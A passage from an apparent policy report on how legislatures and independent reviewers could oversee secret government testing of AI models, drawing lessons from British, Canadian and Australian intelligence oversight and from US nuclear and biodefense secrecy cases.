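Legislators have learned some facts about the testing process by asking. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, and that testers had used this access to identify risks (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A member who knows that a test took place can ask how long it lasted and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

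On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members much more when he read to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees, from a letter that UK AISI had sent him over the weekend. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The government published the letter the same day, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A prime minister can evidently release the institute's advice quickly if he or she wants to. But the reported passages contain the institute's general judgment, without test results that would let members check it.

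To learn about unpublished results, a member could ask a written question, which a minister can decline to answer in detail, or persuade a committee to seek a private briefing. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, might be more useful. The ISC notes that it has regular access to secret material within its own area of work. NAO auditors could compare the tests UK AISI planned with those it finished, as the GAO could in the United States.

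Britain's Freedom of Information Act is less promising because it completely exempts information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. Since 2013 the exemption has also covered the ISC. A request is more likely to succeed if it asks for UK AISI records that don't involve GCHQ.

### Findings shared with allies

Intelligence agencies generally follow the "control principle", under which the country that supplies information decides who else may see it. Malcolm Rifkind, an ISC chair, called it "a key facet of intelligence sharing relationships" in 2011. The 2013 Act accordingly treats information from a foreign government as sensitive unless that government consents to its disclosure. A minister who judges that national security requires it may then withhold the information even from the ISC.

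Suppose UK AISI and CAISI jointly test an unreleased model, using a software flaw supplied by the NSA. The minister could give a parliamentary committee UK AISI's scores, subject to any promises made to the developer. Sharing CAISI's scores would normally require American agreement. The part of the test transcript that describes the flaw would almost certainly not reach an ordinary committee and might not reach the ISC.

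American legislators could face the same obstacle in reverse, because Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorized disclosure of a foreign government's information harms national security. Each government could then tell its legislature that it was waiting for the other's consent. The two agencies could avoid this by agreeing on a public version before they begin, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows they can publish together.

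Protecting allies' secrets need not remove much from a published report. In 2018, after press claims that the United States had censored the ISC's reports on the treatment of detainees, the chair replied that the committee had redacted one word in over 300 pages to meet an American concern. But the asterisks that mark redactions show only where the committee saw material it could not print. In the same inquiry, the government refused to let the committee question some of the intelligence officers involved, and the committee stopped taking evidence. When a legislator asked in 2026 whether ministers would let the ISC summon witnesses, the security minister answered that the 2013 Act was designed to give it the access it needs (Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026)).

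The United States can also stop Britain from testing a model at all. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes this as the reversal of a White House ban on British access to the newest American models. UK AISI might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed Washington if it feared losing access again, though there is no public evidence that it has withheld anything for this reason.

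### Canada and Australia

Canada divides the work between legislators and experts. Its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created in 2017, has up to 11 members with Top Secret clearances. The government appoints them on the prime minister's recommendation. They may review any department's national security or intelligence activity, unless it is a current operation and the minister decides that a review would harm national security. As in Britain, the prime minister can require cuts to their reports. The law also stops members from using parliamentary privilege as a defense if they reveal secrets, a rule that a law professor has challenged in court. A committee member who made a remark like Senator Warner's about Mythos could therefore face prosecution.

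The separate National Security and Intelligence Review Agency consists of appointed experts with a permanent staff. It has a legal right to nearly everything a department holds except Cabinet confidences, so a department cannot refuse it a document merely because it came from an ally.

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security has narrower powers. It reviews the administration and spending of listed intelligence agencies, but by law it may not review their operational methods, particular operations, or information from a foreign government that has not agreed to its disclosure. A secret benchmark could easily count as an operational method. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official, oversees operations and can compel the agencies to produce documents.

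| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the legislators' committee covers | Listed bodies | Any department's national security or intelligence work | Listed intelligence agencies |
| Information from an ally that objects | Minister may withhold it | Minister may withhold some from the committee, but not from the expert agency | Outside the committee's functions |
| Home of the civilian AI institute | Cabinet Office | Industry department | Industry department |
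| Is the institute within the committee's reach? | No | Yes, for work related to national security | No |

None of these Canadian or Australian bodies is known to have published a review of AI model testing, so Canada's advantage is still theoretical. People could also dispute whether a particular test relates to national security. A test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons surely does, but a test of how often it gives wrong medical advice probably doesn't.

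### Civilian department or intelligence agency

If GCHQ ran Britain's AI tests, the ISC could already demand the reports, and ministers would need a legal ground to refuse. The public would probably see less, since GCHQ depends on secrecy and has little reason to publish its results. UK AISI, a civilian institute, has published detailed results, and ordinary parliamentary committees can question its director in public. However, those committees are poorly equipped to handle any material it keeps secret.

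The White House told CAISI, a civilian agency, to stop publishing, so civilian control of the tests doesn't guarantee openness. If the tests moved to an intelligence agency, a committee with security clearance might still lack the staff or interest to examine them.

The Canadian law largely avoids the choice by letting overseers review the work in whichever department does it. Britain could get most of that benefit without moving UK AISI again. In 2020 two ministers added the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, to the ISC's remit by letter. The prime minister and the ISC could similarly agree to add the institute's classified tests and leave its published work and budget to the ordinary committees.

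## Nuclear precedents

From 1946 the federal government controlled nearly all nuclear technology in the United States. Congress and outside scientists have since tried several ways of checking this secret program. Many of the older records are now open, so researchers can compare what officials knew with what they told the public.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that built and tested nuclear weapons, and a congressional committee to watch it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes its unusual powers:

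- The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", as intelligence agencies must now do for the intelligence committees. From 1954 the defense department owed it the same duty on atomic matters, and every other agency had to answer its requests on the subject.
- Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and it could send legislation to both chambers.
- It had about 20 staff, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.
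- From 1951 the AEC had to wait 30 days before sharing restricted atomic data with another country, which gave the committee time to object.

Legislators outside the Joint Committee knew little about nuclear weapons. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee insisted on hearing about decisions before the AEC made them, so it could influence a program instead of objecting to it later.

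The committee's main weakness was that its members wanted the program to grow. Congress had told the AEC to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and the committee often thought the agency was promoting it too slowly. In 1956 two members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed making the AEC build six reactors of different designs. The historian J. Samuel Walker writes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that the committee often complained about licensing and safety rules that it saw as obstacles. When public opposition grew in the late 1960s, the committee and the agency drew closer together to defend the program.

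Other legislators could do little to correct this, because few of them had the information or the interest. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it. Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976, and Congress abolished it in August 1977. A 1977 law, reprinted by govinfo, gave the ordinary committees that oversaw the agencies the right to be kept informed about civilian and military nuclear work.

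The Joint Committee still achieved a lot, and it knew more about its subject than almost any committee since. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the intelligence committees already had the same legal right to information, and that the Joint Committee's power had owed much to its members' personalities and to presidents who did not resist.

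A joint committee on AI, which Senator Van Hollen has supported, could have the same problem. Many legislators want American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and a committee that saw this as its mission might not welcome a finding that would delay a release. Congress could reduce the risk by letting other committees read the same reports and by limiting how long members serve on the joint committee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had no such limit, and its membership changed slowly.

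### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident a nuclear power plant might have. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage outside the plant. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to covering up to $500 million in claims after an accident. The program was due to stop covering new reactors in 1967. In 1964 Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study before the agency sought an extension.

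The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had done the original study. Reactors had become much larger since 1957 and so contained more radioactive material. The scientists imagined an accident in which the core melted, all the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. Walker reports that they expected such an accident to contaminate up to 100,000 square kilometers and cause $17 billion in damage. An early estimate put deaths as high as 45,000, but the scientists left out casualties because the numbers were so uncertain and would cause alarm.

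If AEC officials published the figures, opponents of nuclear power and the coal industry would use them. If they instead assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage would be so small that Congress might ask why the industry needed government insurance.

They hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, hoping that a low figure would make the damage estimates less frightening. Using data from 1,500 reactor-years of operation, its analysts were 95% certain that the probability was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. At that limit, a country with 1,000 reactors would average two catastrophes a year.

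That figure reflects the shortage of data more than the safety of reactors. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of going 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)^1500, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 500. A perfectly safe reactor with the same short record would have had the same upper limit. The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. If a model fails at an attack in all ten attempts, the testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%.

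A second method relied partly on expert judgment and gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC's regulatory staff thought these estimates useless.

The AEC showed drafts of the study to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group. The committee's members advised the agency to say as little as possible. Commissioner John Palfrey at first disagreed. He told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on a city but too large for a reactor's manufacturer to bear, and that withholding the study would make this look even worse.

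On 18 June 1965 the AEC sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter instead of a report. The letter stressed that a major accident was very unlikely and said that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, without giving a number. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had shown Holifield a draft and obtained his approval. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to write about the study. When a campaigner asked for a copy, Palfrey wrote back that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

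Palfrey's answer was misleading, though the AEC could say that the report was unfinished. Walker found that the AEC withheld the study for political and commercial reasons, not to protect a military secret. An agency may not need to classify a bad result to keep it from the public, because it can stop work at the draft stage. An overseer who asks the NSA or CAISI only for completed evaluations could miss a test that officials abandoned when it began to go badly.

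The Joint Committee was legally entitled to everything the AEC knew, but Holifield, its most active member, accepted a letter that left out the results of the study he had requested. It is not clear how much he knew about the drafts. He wanted Congress to extend the insurance program, so he had little reason to ask.

Walker is fairly sympathetic to the AEC. He thinks the study had no major new findings about reactor safety and that the agency was right to expect opponents to exploit the study. But he calls the decision to suppress it "inept as well as ill-advised", because too many people already knew about it. By October 1965 a magazine article had accused the AEC of hiding the study.

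The drafts stayed unpublished for about eight years. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, credits their release in 1973 to a Freedom of Information Act request by the Union of Concerned Scientists. By then the AEC had refused Senator Mike Gravel's request but promised him a new study. That promise contributed to WASH-1400, a much larger study published in 1975, which estimated the probability of accidents as well as their consequences. Wellock notes that the AEC's successor partly rejected WASH-1400 in 1979 over flaws in its methods, but that the study had correctly identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. Publishing WASH-740's update in 1965 might have started that work sooner, though the computers and methods of the time were less capable.

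### Three physicists inside the weapons program

By 1990 Congress had reason to doubt official assurances about the safety of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) describes a Senate hearing that May at which Energy Department officials said that all the weapons were now safe. The directors of the three national weapons laboratories cast doubt on that claim at the same hearing. The officials themselves admitted that several types of warhead had had problems that could make the warheads burst open and scatter radioactive material.

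The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. John Foster had been director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design warheads, and Charles Townes of Berkeley had advised several administrations on strategic weapons. They presented their findings at a hearing on 18 December 1990, and the committee published their report as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

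In a crash or a fire, the chemical explosive around a warhead's plutonium core might go off and spread plutonium over a wide area. In the worst case, it could also cause a nuclear explosion. The panel reported that newer computer calculations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than previously believed for some warheads. It also questioned the safety of the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads sit around a rocket motor with propellant that can itself detonate. It favored wider use of explosives that are much harder to set off by accident and of plutonium cores that better withstand fire.

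Officials had already addressed one of the most urgent problems by temporarily removing SRAM-A missiles, short-range weapons carried by bombers, from aircraft on alert, according to the extract published as Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. The panel therefore can't take full credit for that change. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and began withdrawing many short-range nuclear weapons, more because of the end of the Cold War than because of the panel's report. The Navy kept the Trident II. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* described the panel's concerns as mostly resolved, partly because the government had retired the older weapons. The group is a critic of the weapons laboratories, so it had no obvious motive to play down those concerns.

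The panel's most useful contribution may have been its public explanation of the problem. Members of Congress without clearances could read which systems worried the physicists and why, while the details of warhead design stayed secret. The report also gave them a basis for debate. Some legislators who wanted to ban nuclear tests asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to assess separately whether fixing the weapons would require more tests.

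All three physicists had worked closely with the government for years, and Foster had run one of the laboratories whose designs he was reviewing. An outsider would have needed months to learn what to ask. The physicists contradicted what officials had been saying, even though their closeness to the program might have made them too forgiving. A committee could appoint a similar panel to examine the NSA's AI benchmark, with a chair from outside both the agency and the developers.

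### Letters that nobody may edit

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so officials have to judge whether old warheads still work without detonating one. The law requires this judgment every year. According to CustomsMobile, the provision, long known as section 2525 of title 50, is now section 6117 of title 10. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack assigns the job to the heads of the three national security laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of US Strategic Command, who would use the weapons in a war.

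Each laboratory head must have a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The red team reviews the assessment, challenges it and gives the laboratory head its findings. The NNSA may also set up a team from a competing laboratory to redo the calculations for a warhead from the original data. The results then move up a fixed schedule:

1. By 1 December, each laboratory head and the commander report to the responsible cabinet secretary and a council of senior officials. They must say whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test. The laboratory heads must also say whether their tools and methods are adequate.
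2. By 1 February, the secretaries of defense and energy send the president every report "without change". They may add comments.
3. By 15 March, the president forwards everything to Congress, again with any comments.
4. If the president misses that date, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees themselves by 30 March.

A cabinet secretary who disagrees with a laboratory head can add a separate comment but cannot change the letter. The fallback briefing is also valuable because a president cannot keep the findings from Congress just by failing to forward them.

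The process has weaknesses, though. The red team reports to the laboratory head it is challenging, who also summarizes its criticisms for Washington and could describe a serious objection in one mild sentence. Its experts also come from organizations that depend on the same budget. And the law requires the submissions to Congress to be "in classified form only", so the public has to trust that the process works.

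For AI tests, Congress could require the head of each testing unit to sign a short finding on every model, and forbid the White House to change it before it reached the intelligence committees. Letting a red team send its objections directly to Congress would be better still, because it would correct the main defect in the nuclear version. The committees could then read any disagreement between the unit head and the red team instead of guessing whether anyone had objected.

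### JASON and the age of plutonium

Congress has sometimes obtained a public answer to a question about secret weapons. Scientists were unsure how long the plutonium cores of warheads, called pits, would remain reliable as the plutonium slowly decayed, and the answer affected how many new pits the government needed to make. In early 2004 Nuclear Watch, a group opposed to expanding pit production, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review of the government's research and an unclassified report on the results. Nuclear Watch (2006) says that he succeeded.

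The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had assumed that plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, would last 45 years. Los Alamos and Livermore did five years of classified work on pit lifetimes, which was then reviewed by JASON, a group of independent scientists that has long advised the government on secret technical matters. The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to the NNSA announcement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006). JASON's review found that most types had "credible lifetimes of at least 100 years", according to the unclassified summary quoted in Secrecy News' *New from JASON*.

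Readers could see why pit lifetime mattered without access to classified information. At the time, the NNSA was proposing a complex that could make at least 125 pits a year. That rate could eventually sustain about 5,600 weapons if pits last 45 years, or 12,500 if they last 100. The calculation assumes that pits wear out at an even rate, which they won't if the government made many of them at about the same time, but both critics and supporters can use it in their arguments.

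The summary did not settle everything. In the copy posted by Equipo Nizkor, JASON recommended more research and said that the classified report contained a fuller version of the summary. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) also noted that a warhead can fail for other reasons, such as corrosion or aging explosives. Still, the public had a definite finding from people who had seen the secret data and did not run the program.

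Later reviews had mixed results. Congress asked for another unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary (quoted in Nuclear Watch, 2022), but JASON said the subject was too broad for its 2019 summer study and wrote a letter instead. The NNSA sent Congress an unclassified copy of JASON's *Pit Aging* (2019) along with the laboratories' responses, noting that these did not necessarily represent its own views. Sending both is a good way to handle disagreement because readers can compare the review with the laboratories' responses.

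Congress then required a further study, which JASON finished in March 2026. The summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is marked "Unclassified", but a notice limits it to the NNSA and its contractors. On 15 July the government supplied a copy with the summary's text blacked out under FOIA's exemption for internal deliberation, and the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch posted it. Another copy includes the text. Its first sentence says only that Congress had required the study, which officials had little reason to protect as a deliberation.

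The NNSA did release the summary, and the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* reports its main findings. JASON found little cause for alarm about aging but still encouraged the agency to build up its ability to make pits in case problems appeared later. Both sides of the argument over pit production could cite these findings in support. The redacted copy shows that requiring an "unclassified" report does not guarantee that the public will see it. A law on AI tests should therefore require the agency to publish the report by a specified date.

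### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

In 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate experiments in which the government had exposed people to radiation. In one, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. The committee could search secret files across the government, and it found evidence that officials had kept some of the work secret for reasons that had little to do with national security.

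In an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) memo of 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood instructed officials to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" by classifying them as secret, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). Haywood and some others who privately favored this secrecy also helped propose a public policy of openness that same year. An AEC review board thanked them and called secrecy in science "distasteful", according to Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994).

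Staff soon applied the instruction more broadly than its author had intended. According to a May 1947 note cited in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, they were applying it to routine health checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures. Another colonel had to explain that it was meant only for experiments in which someone had deliberately put radioactive material into a person's body. Staff who are unsure what might embarrass their agency will probably withhold too much.

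This kind of secrecy also hid useful science. The report on the plutonium injections helped establish safety procedures for plutonium workers, but the public could not see it until 1971. The Department of Energy's account suggests that officials were embarrassed because the AEC's general manager had laid down rules for human experiments in 1947. Anyone who read the report could have asked whether the doctors had followed them. The Defense Department's own rules, from 1953, were themselves secret. People cannot easily complain that an agency broke a rule they don't know, and the same is true of the unpublished framework for AI testing.

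The committee accepted that the line between security and embarrassment can be hard to draw. Its final report, reproduced by the Department of Energy, gives the example of an intense national crisis, when the government could properly withhold information whose release might prevent a successful outcome. The committee did not consider a program's fear of embarrassment or lawsuits the same kind of reason for secrecy.

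Press reports about the plutonium injections had appeared as early as 1976, and Congress held hearings in 1986, but little happened until a newspaper investigation and a new energy secretary revived the subject in 1993. After the committee reported in October 1995, the administration opened many of the records and changed rules that had kept documents secret for too long. Clinton also created a national bioethics commission. These changes came decades too late for many of the people in the experiments. According to the American Institute of Physics, the committee also recommended compensation where the government had concealed its role to avoid liability or embarrassment.

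Executive Order 13526 contains a valuable ban on classifying information to spare an agency embarrassment, but few officials today would write down that motive as plainly as Haywood did. An inspector general reviewing a classified AI test would more often have to ask which sentence in the report could help an enemy, and how. If the only damaging sentence said that the testers ran out of time, the agency would have no good reason to keep it secret.

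### What carries over to AI models

Some of these methods would work for AI with few changes. Congress could order that it receive findings unedited, appoint a cleared panel, or require a public summary from independent reviewers. The difficulties come from the models, who owns them, and where the experts work.

A type of warhead stays in service for decades, so the laboratories assess the same design every year and have many chances to correct a mistake. The NSA may test an AI model for less than 30 days, and the developer may replace it within months. An annual report on each model would mostly describe products that few people still used. The benchmark should stay in use longer than any one model, even if the agency has to keep making it harder. A red team could review the benchmark once a year and report which dangerous abilities it could not detect, and the testers could send Congress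 a brief finding as they finished each model.

The speed of change in AI also weakens the case for long secrecy. A detail of warhead design can help a weapons program 50 years later, but a withdrawn model's score is much less useful to an attacker unless it reveals an unfixed flaw or a test question the agency still uses. The government could therefore set a date for publishing most results, perhaps a year after the model's release, and require officials to justify each exception.

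Private ownership makes AI models harder to inspect than warheads. The government owned the warheads, so it could give Drell's panel whatever data it needed. An AI developer lends its model for a short time. If nobody keeps the exact version that the NSA tested, a later panel can read the records but can't repeat the test. The framework could require developers to preserve that version securely for several years. Private ownership also limits the remedy, because the NSA can't withdraw a company's model the way the Air Force could take a missile off its own bombers.

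In this respect the withheld reactor study is a closer precedent than the weapons cases. Private companies were building the reactors, and the agency responsible for safety also wanted the industry to succeed. It consulted the companies about an alarming result before deciding what to tell the public. Officials working on AI today face similar pressure, because the administration wants to promote American AI and depends on developers to volunteer their models.

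The nuclear laboratories could borrow reviewers from one another because the government paid for all of them. AI developers employ many of the best specialists, but a company would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff examine an unreleased model. University researchers have fewer commercial conflicts, though many lack clearances and some depend on developers for funding or computing power. The government would probably need a standing group like JASON, with members cleared in advance, because 30 days is too short to recruit a new group for each model.

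Once a developer releases a model, independent researchers can test whether it can do something the government said it could not. Outsiders never had this advantage with nuclear warheads, because no citizen could check a plutonium pit. The researchers may still have to work with the model's safeguards switched on, and they won't know the secret threshold.

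## Biodefense precedents

Officials who assess biological threats have much the same difficulties as AI testers. They have to estimate what an adversary could do with a dangerous technology, and publishing an estimate may show the adversary which method works best. They also have few real attacks to check their predictions against. The research can itself be dangerous, because finding out whether a modified germ defeats a vaccine may require making the germ, just as testing a model's hacking ability may produce a working attack.

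Officials who lack good evidence about an enemy may assume that it can do whatever they can. American and British planners made this mistake in the Second World War, according to *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani 2007). They thought Germany was probably ahead of them on anthrax bombs, but it had no such program. AI testers could exaggerate a risk in the same way by assuming that criminals would do everything a model makes possible.

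### How the 2006 assessment worked

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. Battelle, a research contractor, carried it out in nine months. The classified assessment ranked 28 germs and toxins by the risk that terrorists would kill people with them.

DHS adapted a method that engineers use to assess the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. The method owes much to WASH-1400, a 1975 reactor study. Analysts draw an event tree, which divides an attack into stages and gives each possible outcome a probability. The DHS tree had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The stages included the choice of target and agent, production, transport, and several chances for the authorities to intervene.

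In a much smaller, invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a group attempts an attack in a given year, a 30% chance that it chooses germ A, a 50% chance that it manages to produce the germ, and a 40% chance that nobody stops it. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.006. If such an attack would kill 2,000 people on average, germ A would be expected to cause 12 deaths a year. The real calculation added up as many as 192,928 scenarios for a single agent. Because the experts were unsure of the probabilities, they gave ranges, and the computer repeated the calculation 500 times with different values from those ranges.

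DHS then "normalized" the results by dividing each agent's risk by the total for all 28. If the only other agent in the example were germ B, with 4 expected deaths a year, A would have 75% of the risk and B 25%. If the chance of an attempt were really 1%, not 10%, the expected deaths would fall to 1.2 and 0.4, but the shares would stay the same. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell whether bioterrorism was a large or small danger.

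### What the reviewers found

In 2006 DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment. The request covered only the method, whereas the physicists who examined nuclear warheads in 1990 had judged the weapons themselves. The Council's 13-member committee included statisticians, risk analysts and public health specialists. In an interim report in early 2007, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete".

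Their final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (National Research Council, September 2008), was much harsher. It lists unnecessarily complicated models, a doubtful way of representing terrorists, and mathematical and statistical mistakes that "corrupted results". The committee advised against using the existing framework to analyze the risk of biological, chemical or radioactive threats.

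The most important criticism was that DHS had asked experts how likely terrorists were to choose each agent and entered the answers as fixed probabilities, although terrorists can adapt to what a government does. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against germ A, they may switch to germ B, and a model with fixed probabilities would overstate the vaccine's benefit. The committee recommended models that calculate terrorists' choices instead of taking them as inputs. AI evaluations can have the same problem, because criminals who find one AI model's safeguards too strong may use another.

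The committee also told DHS to stop normalizing its results, saying that this had "irreparably" damaged their usefulness for decisions about managing risk. It suspected that DHS had normalized them in a well-intentioned effort to make the estimates look less stark. Its other recommendations included using a simpler model of how disease spreads and estimating economic, environmental and agricultural harm as well as illness and death.

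### How much the committee saw

The committee received a classified briefing on the results in August 2006. In a draft of the final report, it said its verdict had changed because it had been given the assessment itself only after the interim report. DHS (2008) disputed this. Security records showed that the department had sent copies to the chair, another member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006, at least three months before the interim report. Both accounts could be true if those copies did not reach the other members in time.

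Even with the full report, the committee could not work out the actual numbers of expected deaths, because DHS had divided them by a number it did not state. The report also did not define all the variables in the model, and DHS wrote out the mathematics only after the committee asked. The department did not brief the committee on its separate studies of single agents. Secrecy limited the Academies' own quality control even more, because their peer reviewers could not read the classified assessment and had to judge the committee's criticisms from the committee's description of it.

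DHS also saw the criticism before the public did, because it received the draft in January 2008 to check it for secrets. It also sent the Academies a list of technical objections. According to the National Research Council (2008), the committee made a few changes after the security review to statements that readers might misinterpret. The main verdict did not change, but the public waited eight months for it. An agency that hires outsiders to review a secret AI test will probably also see the draft early, so the contract should limit how long the security check can take and what the agency may remove.

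### The department's reply

DHS argued that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed terrorists would know which choices would kill the most people, which even the US government could not always predict. This is a good objection to a worst-case model, but DHS's reply does less to answer the point about adaptation, because an analyst's estimate of what terrorists want today does not show how they would respond to a new vaccine.

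The department replied that it had explained the normalization procedure and that its White House customers wanted a ranking. A ranking can help officials divide a biodefense budget among 28 agents, but not decide how large the budget should be. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that the department's process did not indicate how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

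DHS admitted one mathematical mistake, in an equation for repeated attacks, but said it did not affect the published ranking because the results were normalized. That may be correct, but it also supports the committee's case, because normalization that cancels out an error in the total risk also prevents readers from noticing it.

The department's most damaging charge was that the committee had reviewed the wrong disease model. It said the committee had criticized a model proposed for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. It added that the criticism relied heavily on an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had seen only part of one presentation. In the final report, the committee thanks Lipsitch for letting it paraphrase his remarks, but this does not show whether he had seen the right model, and readers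 without access to the assessment cannot check.

DHS had two analysts poll other specialists on whether event trees are suitable for studying terrorism. The names in their letter, which DHS attached to its rebuttal, include Vicki Bier and John Garrick. Bier had peer-reviewed the committee's report and Garrick had overseen the peer review, so the pool of qualified people was evidently small.

In October 2008, DHS posted the 272-page review on its website with its own rebuttal and promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations (DHS 2008). It had already added economic, environmental and agricultural effects to its 2008 assessment, and it planned work on other ways of modeling terrorists. But it continued to report relative risk, and the committee, though it could criticize the department publicly, had no power to make it change.

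Outsiders could still read how each stage of the tree worked and what a panel of experts thought was wrong with it, without learning which agent ranked first. The panel illustrated the main chart with fictitious data. A public review can often cover the method of a secret assessment without revealing its results. The NSA could let a similar panel use an invented model and threshold to describe how the agency's AI benchmark turns test scores into a judgment. The panel would have to omit the test questions, but it could say whether the scoring made sense.

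### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

Reviewing a calculation is easier than reviewing secret laboratory work, especially when few people know that the work exists. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret projects that imitated steps in making a biological weapon (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*). The Pentagon's project of the late 1990s was called Bacchus (The Texas Observer, *Building the Bio-Bombs*).

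| Project | Agency | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, without a fuse, and tested how it spread its contents |
| Bacchus | Pentagon | Built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts and ran it with harmless substitutes |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to make a modified anthrax strain, first reported by Russian scientists, to test the American vaccine; had not yet made it |

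The CIA said it had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional committees. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke also cited legal reviews and briefings to Congress, according to a transcript in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). She did not say which members were briefed, on what, or when. Former Clinton officials told the Times that the Pentagon never told the White House about the factory, and that the White House learned of the bomb project only after it was under way. President Clinton was not briefed on any of this work. It is therefore unclear how much the briefings to Congress covered.

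Other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, apparently learned of the projects from the newspaper. A few weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have required members to disclose some defensive research sites and open them to inspection. Officials told the Times that a significant reason was the need to keep such projects secret. Clarke denied any connection and said the agreement would have made biodefense very hard.

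The legal dispute was over the treaty's wording. The treaty allows germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which gives a fairly strong legal defense for using a small amount of modified anthrax to test a vaccine. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". CIA and White House lawyers concluded that the bomblet was lawful because its purpose was defensive, and intelligence officials stressed that it could not have worked as a weapon. A State Department official replied that the ban covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

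The bomblet was the hardest project to defend. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* reports that Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led a Federation of American Scientists group on biological weapons, considered the two Pentagon projects permissible, and it discusses the bomblet separately. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

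The government's best argument was that it could not prepare for weapons it did not understand. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bomblets, and the Russians had not supplied a sample of the anthrax strain despite repeated promises. Clarke defended the secrecy by saying that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about the work.

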